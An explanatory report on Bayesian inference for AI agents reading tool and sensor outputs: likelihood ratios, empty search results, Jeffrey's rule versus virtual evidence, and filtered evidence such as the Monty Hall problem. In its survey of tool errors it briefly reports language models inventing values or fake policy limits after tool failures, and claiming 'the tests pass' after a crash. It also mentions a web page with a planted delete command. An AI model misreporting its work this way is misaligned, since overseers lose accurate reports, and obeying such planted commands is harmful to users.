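# How AI agents should infer hidden states from tool and sensor outputs

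## Reports and the states they are about

An AI agent is a program that pursues a task through a series of actions, usually with a large language model choosing each step. Many of those actions are calls to tools. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) lists file systems, databases, shells and APIs (interfaces through which one program uses another) as typical tools. A camera serves the same purpose for a robot, as does a thermometer for a building controller. The agent calls a tool because it needs a fact about the world, but the tool's output may not match that fact. This report is about how an agent should infer the fact from the output.

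The problem is much older than language models. A navigation receiver estimates a car's position from noisy satellite signals, and a court works out what happened from the accounts of people who may have seen or remembered it wrongly. In engineering, filtering means estimating a state that keeps changing while readings arrive, and sensor fusion means combining several sources of information about the same quantity. Both use ordinary probability theory.

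### From state to output to belief

A hidden state is a fact that the agent wants to know but cannot observe directly. A tool interacts with that state, or with something connected to it, and returns an output (or report). The agent observes only this output and uses it to revise its belief, meaning the probability it assigns to each possible state. The agent must therefore reason from effect to cause, which is harder than reasoning from cause to effect because different states can produce the same output.

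Suppose an agent calls a status tool to check on a server that hosts a website. "The tool reports that the server is down" is a claim about the tool rather than the server, and it can be true while the server is running. For example, the network between the two may be so congested that the tool gets no answer within its time limit and returns "down", even though visitors are using the site as usual. If the agent has seen only this report but writes "the server is down" in its notes, it will have no record that the claim came from one tool's output when the access logs later show normal traffic.

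Scholars of legal evidence developed this distinction carefully because courts depend on it. Secular Frontier's *How to Think about Historical Evidence about Anything, Part 1* (2016), a blog post that follows the evidence scholar David Schum, writes E for an event and E* for a witness's testimony that E occurred. E* would entail E only if the witness were perfectly credible. Otherwise, E* is evidence for E to the degree that the witness is credible. The same argument applies when the report comes from a tool instead of a witness.

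After inferring a state from a report, an agent usually has to judge what that state implies about the question it is trying to answer. *Formal and empirical research on cascaded inference in jurisprudence* gives the case of a less than perfectly credible witness who places the defendant at the scene of a crime. The court must first judge whether the defendant was there, and then how strongly being there bears on guilt. Similarly, an agent investigating whether last night's software update broke the website must judge whether the output "down" reflects an actual outage, and then whether the update caused it. Schum (2013) credits the jurist John Henry Wigmore with methods for building arguments about both the credibility and the relevance of evidence. An agent can go wrong on either, for example by relying on a reading that is accurate but irrelevant because it comes from the wrong server.

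The question here is whether an agent should believe what an output reports. Whether it should obey an instruction found in the output is a separate question, since a web page can give the correct date of an outage and also contain a planted command to delete files.

### How different tools err

Physical sensors are the best understood. Every measurement carries some noise, as *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (2026) notes, so repeated readings of an unchanging quantity scatter around it. Faults come on top of the noise. Borhani, Andalibi and Asgari (2026), in *Tureis*, a study of smart-home devices, separate fail-stop faults, where the sensor shuts down, from faults where it keeps producing data and the data are wrong. They list five common faults of the latter sort:

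- An outlier is an isolated reading outside the expected range.
- A spike is a short run of readings that change far too fast.
- High noise is an unusual amount of scatter.
- A stuck-at fault replaces the true reading *x*[*k*] at each time step *k* with a constant *s* for as long as the fault lasts.
- Drift adds an error *d*(*k* − *τ*) that grows steadily from the moment *τ* when the fault begins.

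The stuck value *s* can lie well inside the normal range. A thermometer stuck at 21 degrees gives the same readings as a working one in a room that stays at 21 degrees.

Drift poses a similar problem because it can't be detected from a single reading. *Self-Calibration Methods for Uncontrolled Environments in Sensor Networks* (2019) describes a sensor's calibration as a straight line with an offset (the amount added) and a gain (the factor by which the sensor scales its input). It describes drift as the slow change in those two numbers after the sensor leaves the factory. One data sheet for electrochemical sensors limits the drift in gain to 5% a year, which still allows an error of about 10% after two years.

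In *Fault Detection in Axial Deformation Sensors for Hydraulic Turbine Head-Cover Fastening Bolts*, Yujra Rivas, Vyacheslavov and colleagues (2026) show how long such an error can go unnoticed even when someone is looking for it. They took recordings from displacement sensors on the bolts of a hydroelectric turbine, added simulated faults, and compared the altered readings with a model's predictions. When a drift of 2.5 micrometres began at the 4,000th measurement, the readings visibly departed from the predictions only from about the 8,000th. A drift of 1 micrometre never stood out. This was partly because the model corrected its predictions toward the faulty readings, which hid some of the fault.

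*A Survey on Data Quality for Dependable Monitoring in Wireless Sensor Networks* states that a sensor's faulty behaviour shows only in the values it produces. The sensor's condition is therefore also a hidden state, which the agent has to infer from the same readings it is trying to use.

Retrieval tools, such as search engines and document stores, return text that may be false, fail to answer the question, or be out of date. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) distinguishes missed retrieval, where the returned passages lack the answer that the right documents contain, from low relevance. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 cases from medicine, law, software and platform policy in which the correct answer had reversed, and tied each to dated official sources. A superseded medical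 guideline can easily mislead, because it was right when it was published and may come from exactly the body that a careful reader would trust. Its wording can be accurate as a record of past advice, but the reader still needs to know whether that advice applies now. In the experiments of *HoH* (2025), a benchmark for outdated information, language models that received only outdated passages did worse than models that received nothing relevant.

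Code execution is safer in one respect, because an interpreter nearly always returns what the program computed. But the program may not correctly answer the question it was written for. *SemGuard* (2025) attributes over 60% of the faults in model-written code to semantic errors, where the code compiles but doesn't do what its author intended. That share may grow as models improve. In the quantum-computing tasks of *Can LLMs Solve Science or Just Write Code?* (2026), weaker models mostly failed with code that would not run or that misused a library, while stronger models tended to fail with inaccurate numbers. These tasks cover one narrow field, but the pattern seems general, since a crash is the easiest failure to notice and repair.

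Running the agent again does not necessarily help either, because the runs can agree on a wrong answer. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) describes a bug in Astropy, an astronomy library, that a programmer could fix by changing four lines to remove an unwanted data conversion. In all five of its runs, Claude misread the task, kept the conversion and added a warning about it, which did not solve the problem. GPT-5 made the same mistake in all five of its runs.

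A learned predictor's error rate depends on where people use it, so it makes little sense to ask for that rate without naming the setting. The Epic Sepsis Model is a commercial program that scores hospital patients from 0 to 100 for their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested its second version on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. For each system, they chose the alert threshold that caught 60% of the sepsis cases. At that threshold, the model also flagged 17% of the encounters without sepsis at the University of Michigan and 4% at MetroHealth in Cleveland. The thresholds were 14 and 35, so a score of 20 would raise an alert in Michigan but not in Cleveland. The systems differed this much even though all four had already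 tuned the model on their own past patients.

An agent may also rely on a report from another language model. In one experiment in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026), an agent gives a document to a second model and gets back a five-sentence summary without the source text, so it has little to check the summary against. The second model may also use tools that fail. For *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026), Sethi and Kenzhebayev built 1,024 test items in which a tool call always returned something unusable. With a typical deployment prompt, 14.10% of the models' responses either stated a value that the returned data could not support or declined while citing an invented policy or limitation. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026) gives everyday examples of unjustified reports, such as "I verified the page" after a browser timeout or "the tests pass"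 after the test runner crashed. An agent that receives only the sentence "the tests pass" cannot tell whether the tests actually ran.

Lastly, some outputs confirm an action. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, describe a tool call by four things: the action *a*, the response *r*, and the state of the world before and after, *S* and *S′*. They call a tool atomic if *r* faithfully encodes the change from *S* to *S′*. Many real tools fail that test, because the path by which an action changes the world (the effect channel) is separate from the path by which the agent hears about it (the response channel). They list four ways for the two to come apart:

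- **Timeout after dispatch.** The server carries out the request and the reply gets lost. An agent that takes the timeout for a failure and tries again may send a customer two welcome messages.
- **Delayed visibility.** The action succeeds, but the agent checks a copy of the database that the update has not reached yet.
- **Partial success.** The reply carries HTTP code 200, the web's standard signal for success, although only some of the intended changes went through. An invoice record may exist and lack its amount.
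- **Stale conflict.** Another process changes the record after the agent last looked at it, so an action that suited the old state fails against the new one.

Two of these make a success look like a failure. Distrust is therefore not a safe default, because an agent that wrongly concludes a payment failed may pay again.

In some of the failures above, the tool returns an error message or nothing at all, so the agent at least knows that it has learned little. The rest come with no such signal. *When Tools Silently Lie* (2026) stresses that a call can execute successfully while its output supports a wrong conclusion. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) reports that whether language models detect a failure depends largely on whether an error signal comes with it. Yang and colleagues found that, for every tool they tested, agents repeated plausible wrong outputs more than a third of the time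 on average.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

An agent needs a few quantities to judge how strongly an output supports a state. The prior is the probability of the state before the agent takes the report into account, and the posterior is its probability afterwards. A tool's hit rate is how often it reports a condition when the condition is present, and its false-alarm rate is how often it reports the condition when the condition is absent. In medical papers, the hit rate is called sensitivity, and the false-alarm rate is given as one minus the specificity. The likelihood ratio of a report *E* for a state *H* is the probability of *E* if *H* holds, divided by the probability of *E* if *H* does not hold. For a positive report, this is the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate.

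"Likelihood" means the probability of the report given the state, but most people take it to mean the probability of the state given the report. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* calls the term an unfortunate but by now unavoidable choice.

Bayes' theorem connects the two directions:

$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(H)\,P(E \mid H)}{P(E)}$$

The same equation holds for "not *H*". Divide one by the other and *P*(*E*) cancels, which is convenient, because an agent rarely knows offhand how often a tool returns a given output overall. What remains is the odds form:

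$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\text{not } H \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not } H)}$$

Posterior odds equal prior odds times the likelihood ratio. Odds are a probability divided by its complement, so a probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4. *Introduction to Bayes' rule* (Yudkowsky, 2016) gives an example in which one patient is sick for every four who are healthy, and a test comes back positive for 90% of the sick and 30% of the healthy. The prior odds are 1:4 and the likelihood ratio is 3:1, so a positive test moves the odds to 3:4, a probability of about 43%. With many reports in a row, it can be easier to add than to multiply, and Arbital's *Bayes' rule* does this by taking logarithms of both sides.

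The ratio also puts very different tools on a common scale. Assuming the same hit rate at both sites, a sepsis alert has a likelihood ratio of about 3.5 in Michigan (60% divided by 17%) and 15 at MetroHealth. A model that writes "the tests pass" whether or not they do produces a report with a ratio of 1, which leaves the odds unchanged.

### The running example

Suppose the server is down with probability 0.05 at any given moment, which is odds of 1 to 19. Its status tool outputs either "down" or "up". It returns "down" in 95% of outages and 10% of the time when the server is up.

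| State of the server | Tool returns "down" | Tool returns "up" |
|---|---|---|
| Down | 95% | 5% |
| Working | 10% | 90% |

Each row adds up to 100% because it describes what the tool does in one state of the server. The agent knows the column and has to infer the row, which requires the 0.05 as well as the table. Even with the 95%, a single "down" from this tool leaves an outage less likely than not.

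## How much one output should change a belief

Suppose the agent calls the status tool once and gets back "down". The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.10 = 9.5, and the prior of 0.05 equals odds of 1 to 19. Multiplying the two gives posterior odds of 9.5 to 19, or 1 to 2, so the probability of an outage is 1/3.

Counting cases gives the same answer. Over 10,000 calls, the server is down for 500 and working for the other 9,500. The tool outputs "down" in 475 of the outages and in 950 of the other calls, so only 475 of its 1,425 alarms are real. The tool catches nearly every outage, but false alarms outnumber real ones two to one because the server is usually working.

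If the tool outputs "up" instead, the likelihood ratio is 0.05/0.90, or 1 to 18. The odds of an outage fall to 1 to 342, a probability of about 0.003. "Up" is the stronger evidence because it divides the odds by 18, while "down" multiplies them by 9.5. It moves the probability by less than five percentage points only because the agent's prior probability of an outage was already low.

The agent expects "down" with probability 0.1425 and "up" with probability 0.8575. Weighted by those probabilities, the two posteriors average 0.05, the same as the prior. Abram Demski's *Radical Probabilism* (2020), an essay on how rational beliefs change, calls this the conservation of expected evidence. If the agent expected its belief to be higher on average after the call, it would have reason to raise the belief now.

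An agent that treats the alarm as proof raises its probability from 0.05 to 1. This would be right for a tool that never raised a false alarm, but two out of three of this tool's alarms are false. The agent also can't correct the mistake, because updating by Bayes' theorem never lowers a probability of 1, however much normal traffic later appears in the access logs. An agent can keep a plain list of things it believes without assigning each one a probability of 1. Delgrande (2025) describes agents that believe a statement after revising their beliefs even though they give it a probability below 1.

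The same output supports very different conclusions from different priors:

| Prior probability of an outage | After "down" | After "up" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.009 | 0.00006 |
| 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.0006 |
| 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.003 |
| 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.014 |
| 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.05 |

The prior must be above about 0.095 for a "down" result to make an outage more likely than not. The right prior depends on why the agent made the call. For a routine check, the long-run rate of 0.05 is reasonable. If three customers have just complained that the site won't load, the agent should use a much higher prior, and a "down" result may then be enough to conclude that there is an outage.

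When a condition is rare, the meaning of a positive result depends heavily on the test's false-alarm rate. *Getting Wiser from Multiple Data* (Jacobs, 2024) describes a test for a disease that 5% of people have, with a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 40%. *Pearl's and Jeffrey's Update as Modes of Learning in Probabilistic Programming* (Jacobs and Stein, 2023) uses the same prior and hit rate but a false-alarm rate of 5%. After a positive result, the chance of disease is 11% with the first test and 49% with the second.

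All of this assumes that the agent would have seen the output whether or not it was an alarm, which is false if someone forwards only the alarms. It also assumes known error rates, but for a single report the agent needs only their averages. If it thinks the false-alarm rate is equally likely to be 5% or 15%, whatever the state of the server, it can use the average of 10% and get exactly the same posterior.

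### When a tool finds nothing

"No results found" is also a report, and an agent should give it a likelihood ratio like any other. Conservation of expected evidence already implies that it counts for something. If finding an entry in the incident log would make yesterday's outage more probable, then searching and not finding one has to make it less probable. For a search with a given hit rate and false-alarm rate, the ratio is:

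$$\frac{P(\text{nothing found} \mid H)}{P(\text{nothing found} \mid \text{not } H)} = \frac{1 - \text{hit rate}}{1 - \text{false-alarm rate}}$$

Suppose an agent assigns a probability of 0.2 to an outage having happened yesterday. Staff write up only some outages, so a search of the log finds an entry for 60% of all outages. On days without an outage, it returns a misleading entry 2% of the time. An empty result is therefore 0.40/0.98, or about 0.41, times as likely if there was an outage as if there wasn't, which lowers the probability from 0.2 to 0.09. If the agent then writes "there was no outage yesterday", it ignores the 40% of outages that the search misses.

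If staff wrote up nearly everything and the hit rate were 95%, the same empty result would lower the probability to 0.013. But a search can also return an empty list because the agent's login has expired or the query names the wrong table. If this happens in 10% of calls, whatever the log contains, the posterior rises to 0.036, almost three times as high. Even if the search found every outage whenever it ran properly, the 10% of broken calls would keep the posterior at about 0.025. The rate of silent failure limits how much any empty result can prove, so an agent trying to rule something out needs to know that rate at least as much as it needs a thorough search.

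Getting no answer can also be evidence of a problem, so an agent that discards timeouts may lose useful information. For example, a different status tool might run on the same machine as the website, so that an outage often takes the tool down too. If it fails to reply in 40% of outages and 2% of the time otherwise, a failure to reply has a likelihood ratio of 20, twice that of a "down" from the tool in the running example. This raises a prior outage probability of 0.05 to just over 0.5.

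### Tools that may be broken

Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, two philosophers of science, built a model of partly reliable witnesses and instruments in their book *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003). In this model, a reliable instrument always reports the truth. An unreliable one ignores the world and gives a positive report with some fixed probability *a*. The agent does not know which it has, and gives "reliable" a probability *r*. With a prior *h* for the hypothesis *H*, a positive report *E* leads to:

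$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{h\,\bigl(r + a(1-r)\bigr)}{hr + a(1-r)} \qquad\qquad P(\text{reliable} \mid E) = \frac{hr}{hr + a(1-r)}$$

The status tool fits this model exactly if it works with probability 0.85 and, when broken, outputs "down" at random two thirds of the time. Its hit rate is then 0.85 + 0.15 × 2/3 = 0.95 and its false-alarm rate is 0.15 × 2/3 = 0.10, as before. The probability of an outage after a "down" output is therefore still 1/3.

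The second formula gives the probability that the tool is working, which the table of error rates doesn't show. One "down" lowers this probability from 0.85 to about 0.30, and one "up" raises it to about 0.94. A "down" should make the agent suspicious of the tool because a working tool is unlikely to output it about a server that is nearly always up, while a broken tool is quite likely to. In general, a positive report lowers trust in its source whenever *h* is smaller than *a*.

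Two tools can have the same error rate and still call for different next steps. If a tool's errors are independent from one call to the next, calling it again is useful, but a tool that is broken for the day may repeat the same error.

### A tool that states its confidence

Many tools attach a number to their answers. Suppose the agent gets back "down, confidence 0.7". There are at least three things this could mean, and they lead to very different beliefs:

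| What the 0.7 means | What the agent does with it | Probability of an outage |
|---|---|---|
| The belief that the agent should now hold | Replaces 0.05 with 0.70 | 0.70 |
| The strength of the evidence, 7 to 3 in favour of an outage | Multiplies its odds of 1 to 19 by 7/3 | 0.11 |
| The tool's own posterior, starting from a prior of 0.2 | Divides out the tool's prior, then multiplies | 0.33 |

In the third case, the tool's posterior odds are 7 to 3 and its prior odds were 1 to 4. Dividing the posterior odds by the prior odds gives a likelihood ratio of 28 to 3, or about 9.3. Applying this ratio to the agent's own odds of 1 to 19 gives a probability of about 0.33. This is almost the same as the result for a plain "down", because updating the tool's prior of 0.2 with the alarm's likelihood ratio of 9.5 gives 0.704, which the tool rounds to 0.7. The tool's 0.7 therefore reflects only the original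 alarm and the tool's prior.

The first reading is risky because moving from 0.05 to 0.70 requires a likelihood ratio of about 44, more than four times that of the plain alarm. An agent that copies the tool's number into its own notes assumes the tool has evidence this strong. This could be true if the tool reads the server's power supply directly, but the agent usually has no reason to think so.

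### Jeffrey's rule and virtual evidence

The first two readings correspond to two general rules. Richard Jeffrey, an American philosopher, proposed the first for cases where experience changes how probable something is without making it certain. Let *E*₁, …, *E*ₙ be a set of possibilities of which exactly one is true. If the agent's new probabilities for them are *q*₁, …, *q*ₙ, then its new probability for any other hypothesis *H* is:

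$$P_{\text{new}}(H) = \sum_i q_i \, P(H \mid E_i)$$

Setting one of the *q*ᵢ to 1 gives ordinary Bayesian updating, as *Belief Revision in Probability Theory* (2013) points out.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl proposed the second rule, virtual evidence. Here the agent receives only the relative likelihoods λ₁, …, λₙ of some unspecified evidence under each possibility, and treats them as it would any other likelihoods:

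$$P_{\text{new}}(H) = \frac{\sum_i \lambda_i \, P(H \text{ and } E_i)}{\sum_i \lambda_i \, P(E_i)}$$

Suppose the agent reads the status tool's output from a blurred screenshot, and an image-reading step returns "down: 70%, up: 30%". The probability of an outage is 0.7 × 0.333 + 0.3 × 0.003, or about 0.23, under Jeffrey's rule and about 0.095 under virtual evidence. The results differ because the agent expected to see "down" in only 14% of calls. To use Jeffrey's rule, the agent must assume that the 70% already takes this into account. With virtual evidence, it assumes only that the blurred shape fits "down" better than "up" by 7 to 3, which raises the probability that the word is "down" from 14% to 28%.

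Jacobs (2019), in *The Mathematics of Changing One's Mind*, finds a similar gap in a medical case. The disease has a prior probability of 1%, and someone who reads the test in the dark is 80% sure it is positive. Jeffrey's rule gives a 12% probability of disease, and Pearl's gives 3%. The rules agree only when the reader is 0% or 100% sure that the test is positive.

Jacobs suggests that Jeffrey's rule corrects a belief to fit a new state of affairs, while Pearl's improves it by factoring in evidence, but admits this guidance is vague. In *Uncertain Evidence in Probabilistic Models and Stochastic Simulators*, Munk, Mead and Wood (2022) choose between the rules based on the literal wording of the evidence. They use Jeffrey's rule for a statement that gives the distribution of a quantity, and virtual evidence for a statement that one value is twice as likely as another to explain the evidence.

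When the wording of an output is not explicit, as with "confidence 0.7", the agent has to find out how the tool computes the number, and in particular whether a prior went into it and whose. In Demski's example, someone asks friends whether an ancient artefact came from aliens. A metallurgist friend knows how metals behave in tests but has no good prior about artefacts, so it makes sense to ask only for likelihoods. An anthropologist friend probably has a better prior about artefacts than the person asking, so the anthropologist's posterior may be worth adopting outright. Similarly, an agent might adopt the conclusion of a service that has monitored the server in question for years, but take only a likelihood ratio from a general-purpose classifier trained on other companies' servers.

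Adopting a posterior has two further conditions. The first, rigidity, is that whatever changed the probability of *E* must not also change the probability of *H* given *E*. Suppose the agent wants to know whether last night's update broke the website (*H*), and a monitoring service reports a probability that the site is down (*E*). If the service raised its estimate partly because it detected that the update failed to install, its report is also direct evidence about the cause. An agent that applied Jeffrey's rule to the report would leave out that evidence and adjust its belief about the cause only as far as the outage itself warrants.

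The second condition is that the stated probabilities must be compatible with the agent's own model. Munk and colleagues prove that virtual evidence always meets this condition, while Jeffrey's rule may not. The condition implies that if the agent adopts every probability a tool reports, those probabilities should average to the agent's prior. The tool with the prior of 0.2 would report 0.70 after an alarm and about 0.014 otherwise, which averages about 0.11 on this server. The server is down only 5% of the time, so the agent can't adopt both numbers and keep its own prior. A mismatch like this means that either the agent's prior or the tool's is wrong, and in this case it is the tool's.

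Physical sensors raise the same problem whenever a reading comes with a margin of error. Munk and colleagues give the example of a falling ball with a recorded time of 0.5 seconds, plus or minus 0.05. The margin might describe where the true time probably lies, given the reading, in which case Jeffrey's rule applies, or how far readings scatter around the true time, in which case virtual evidence applies. A manufacturer who tests a sensor against known values measures the scatter, so an agent should normally treat a data sheet's margin of error as a likelihood.

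The choice between Jeffrey's rule and virtual evidence matters less when the agent's prior is vague compared with the reading. In one worked case, the prior for the hidden quantity is 1 with a standard deviation of 1, and the reading is 2 with a standard deviation of 1. Jeffrey's rule gives an estimate of about 1.9, and virtual evidence gives about 1.5. In another case, the prior has a standard deviation of 5 and the reading has one of 0.5. The two estimates agree to within 0.02 because such a vague prior has little influence even when the agent counts it. In a simulation of a planet with a 210-day orbit, the prior for the orbital period was tight, and misreading the evidence significantly changed the inferred period but left the other orbital parameters mostly unchanged.

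### Why order matters for one rule

The order in which the agent processes reports often affects its final belief under Jeffrey's rule, but not with virtual evidence. Demski shows this with two correlated propositions, which could be outages of two servers, A and B, that share a power supply. At first, there is a 30% chance that both are down, 20% that only A is, 20% that only B is, and 30% that neither is, so each server has a 50% chance of being down. One report then moves the probability that B is down to 60%, and another moves the probability that A is down to 60%.

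| | Jeffrey's rule, B first | Jeffrey's rule, A first | Virtual evidence, either order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both down | 41.5% | 41.5% | 42.9% |
| Only A down | 18.5% | 20.0% | 19.0% |
| Only B down | 20.0% | 18.5% | 19.0% |
| Neither down | 20.0% | 20.0% | 19.0% |

Under Jeffrey's rule, a report sets the new probability of a belief. When the first report moves B to 60%, A rises from 50% to 52% because the two tend to fail together. Moving A to 60% then takes a likelihood ratio of only about 1.4, instead of the 1.5 it would have taken from 50%. The second report therefore counts for less, although its content is the same. Under virtual evidence, each report has a fixed ratio of 1.5, and the ratios are multiplied, so the order of the reports doesn't affect the result.

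Chan and Darwiche (2003), in *On the Revision of Probabilistic Beliefs Using Uncertain Evidence*, ask whether successive revisions should commute (give the same result in any order). The answer seems to depend on what the reports are. Two pings of a server sent a second apart are separate pieces of evidence, and it would be strange if the order in which the agent read them mattered. But if a second engineer studies the first engineer's findings and then gives an overall verdict, that verdict should replace the first engineer's. Jacobs cites a multi-agent design that requires one agent's belief about a shared variable to replace another's.

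Replacing a belief with each tool's latest number is hard to defend as a general policy, because the agent loses everything it knew before the last call. *Belief Revision in Probability Theory* argues that new evidence usually adjusts an earlier opinion and rarely wipes it out.

### Whether anything is certain

The calculations at the start of this section treated it as certain that the tool returned "down". Jeffrey doubted that any observation deserves a probability of 1. Demski imagines an argument about this between Jeffrey and a "dogmatic probabilist", who holds that every rational change of belief is a Bayesian update on something learned with certainty.

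Someone sees a cloth in dim light and becomes 80% confident that it is red. The dogmatist says that some certain observation must lie behind the 80%. Jeffrey asks what it is. It can't be that the person saw a cloth, since that is only very probable. It can't be the light that reached the retina, because nobody knows that in detail. Nor can it be the signals leaving the retina, which have already been processed and travel along a noisy nerve to parts of the brain that process them again. Even if a perfectly certain observation existed somewhere along the way, the next noisy connection would make it only 99% certain.

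The usual defence of the dogmatic view is a Dutch book argument. A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent finds acceptable one by one but that together guarantee a loss. According to the argument, anyone who departs from Bayesian updating is vulnerable to one. Demski replies that the argument gives the bookmaker an unfair advantage by assuming that the bookmaker knows how the agent will update. It therefore applies only to agents that can predict their own updates. Even for those agents, if observations can be uncertain, the argument establishes only rigidity, which Jeffrey's rule satisfies.

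Demski finds Jeffrey's motivation puzzling on its own and offers a different one: an agent can change its mind by thinking for longer. Suppose an agent has a 2,000-line log in memory and at first sees nothing wrong with it, but then works through the timestamps and realises that the server stopped responding at 3 a.m. No new output has arrived, so a standard Bayesian update has nothing to condition on, yet the change of belief is clearly rational. Such changes must still respect conservation of expected evidence, and the agent's beliefs must eventually settle. They must also become calibrated, so that what the agent calls 80% likely happens about 80% of the time.

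An engineer can answer Jeffrey's regress by designing the system to treat the bits it receives as certain. The camera may be faulty or the cable may corrupt its signal, but the system can still take as given which bits reached it. It infers everything else from those bits, including what the camera was pointing at and whether it works. Hardware errors after the bits arrive are rare, and redundant computation can catch most of them. The likelihoods then account for the dim light. The system is certain of a particular pattern of pixels, rather than 80% sure that "the cloth is red", and works out how probable that pattern is for a red cloth and for a brown one.

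Jeffrey's defenders reply that the error-checking below the boundary is itself a way of handling uncertain evidence, so the uncertainty is still there but hidden. Their more practical reply is that to update on "I received this message", an agent needs a model of every way the message could have come about, including faults nobody has thought of, whereas virtual evidence requires only a likelihood ratio.

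For tool outputs, the engineer has the stronger argument. A program stores a tool's reply as exact text, and the chance that the stored word differs from the one it received is tiny compared with a 10% false-alarm rate. Treating the received text as certain also shows how to handle "down, confidence 0.7". The agent can calculate the ratio of how often the tool returns those words during outages to how often it returns them otherwise. If the agent has no record of the tool's past answers, the three readings of the number can substitute for this ratio.

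The boundary helps less if the agent keeps only its own summary of the reply, because it then has to treat that summary as one more report that could be wrong. The boundary also doesn't help an agent that changes its mind after rereading its log, since the log contains the same bits as before. We can describe that change afterward as virtual evidence, because some set of likelihood ratios will produce any shift between probabilities above zero. But we calculate those ratios from the new belief, so the agent can't use them to decide what to believe.

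Jeffrey's position also faces a broader objection, that someone who regards probabilities as subjective can't also call some probability judgements better than others. *Radical Probabilism Revisited* (2022) argues that Jeffrey's view can meet this objection. An agent with a status tool can answer it fairly concretely by comparing its stated probabilities with how often the server later turns out to have been down.

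## Outputs that were selected before the agent saw them

The calculations so far assumed that the agent would see the status tool's output whatever it was. Suppose instead that a script calls the tool ten times and forwards a single "down" to the agent if any call returns one. During an outage, at least one call will almost certainly return "down". When the server is working, each call has a 10% chance of a false alarm, so the chance of at least one in ten calls is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, if the errors are independent. The forwarded "down" therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 1.5 instead of 9.5, and raises the probability of an outage from 0.05 to 0.07. An agent that mistook it for the result of a single call would calculate 0.33.

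The tool really did return "down", but the agent observed the script forwarding a "down", which is a different event with different probabilities. To interpret it, the agent needs to know the protocol, the rule that determines which reports reach it. Under this protocol, if the script is running and forwards nothing, an outage is almost impossible.

The Alignment Forum's *Filtered evidence* defines the term as evidence that someone or something selected because it supports or opposes a hypothesis. The selection need not be deliberate. A search engine also selects evidence when it ranks pages by how well they match a query, as does a logging system that keeps only errors.

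### Monty Hall

The standard example is the Monty Hall problem, named after a game-show host. There is a car behind one of three doors and a goat behind each of the others. The contestant picks door 1. The host, who knows where the car is, opens door 3 and reveals a goat. The problem is whether the contestant should switch to door 2.

If the contestant conditions only on the fact that the car is not behind door 3, doors 1 and 2 each get a probability of 1/2, and switching makes no difference. Grünwald and Halpern (2003), in *Updating Probabilities*, trace the error to the set of possibilities that the contestant uses. The naive space contains only the states of the world, here the three positions of the car. The sophisticated space contains every combination of a state and what the agent might observe in it. If the host always opens a door that hides a goat and that the contestant didn't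 pick, there are four combinations:

| Car is behind | Host opens | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Door 1 | Door 2 | (1 − *a*)/3 |
| Door 1 | Door 3 | *a*/3 |
| Door 2 | Door 3 | 1/3 |
| Door 3 | Door 2 | 1/3 |

Here *a* is the probability that the host opens door 3 when he has a choice. Once he has opened it, only the two middle rows remain, so the probability that the car is behind door 1 is *a*/(1 + *a*). If he chooses at random, *a* = 1/2 and this probability is 1/3, so the contestant should switch. If he opens door 3 whenever he can, *a* = 1 and the probability is 1/2, so naive conditioning is correct. But naive conditioning still gives 1/2 when this same host opens door 2, even though the car must then be behind door 3, and no value of *a* makes it correct for both doors.

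In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, Yudkowsky (2007) considers hosts who follow other rules. One always opens the same door, whatever is behind it, so if that door loses, the two remaining doors are equally likely to win. Another opens a door only if the contestant has already picked the winning one, so the contestant should always stay. All of these hosts can reveal the same losing door, so the contestant can't tell from the door alone which rule the host followed.

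The likelihood ratios in the previous section are already defined on the sophisticated space, because a table of hit rates and false-alarm rates gives the probability of each output in each state. They become wrong when something between the tool and the agent changes which outputs the agent receives.

### Coarsening at random

An agent can ignore the protocol under a condition that statisticians call coarsening at random. Suppose every report is true and tells the agent that the state lies in some set *U*. The condition is:

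$$P(\text{shown } U \mid w) = P(\text{shown } U \mid w') \quad \text{for all possible states } w, w' \text{ in } U$$

For an agent to update on a report's content alone, the report must be equally likely to appear in every state in which it is true. The likelihood ratio between any two of those states is then 1, so receiving the report adds no information beyond its content. The host who chooses at random violates this condition. "Not door 3" is true whether the car is behind door 1 or door 2, but he reveals it half the time in the first case and always in the second.

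Grünwald and Halpern show that coarsening at random seldom holds. It is guaranteed only if the possible reports never overlap, as with a thermometer that displays whole degrees, where "21" and "22" can't both be true. For overlapping reports, they test the condition with a set of equations. Let *γ*₂ and *γ*₃ be the probabilities that the host reveals "not door 2" and "not door 3" when those reports are true. Coarsening at random requires that neither probability depend on where the car is. If the car is behind door 2, he can only reveal "not door 3", so *γ*₃ = 1. If it is behind door 3, he can only reveal "not door 2", so *γ*₂ = 1. If it is behind door 1, he must reveal one or the other, so *γ*₂ + *γ*₃ = 1. These three equations have no solution, so the condition fails here.

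The same contradiction arises for any two overlapping reports that the agent might receive, unless the probability that both are true is 0 or 1. With three reports there are a few more exceptions, such as when exactly two of the three are true in every state and the source tosses a fair coin to choose between them. A search engine or a colleague nearly always has several true things to report, and rarely chooses among them in a way that avoids the contradiction.

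An agent can safely condition on the content of a true reading if the sensor was chosen without regard to the state and each sensor divides the possible states into ranges that don't overlap. For example, the agent might poll five such sensors in a fixed rotation. Conditioning on the content is no longer safe if the agent's software shows it only the sensor with the most alarming value.

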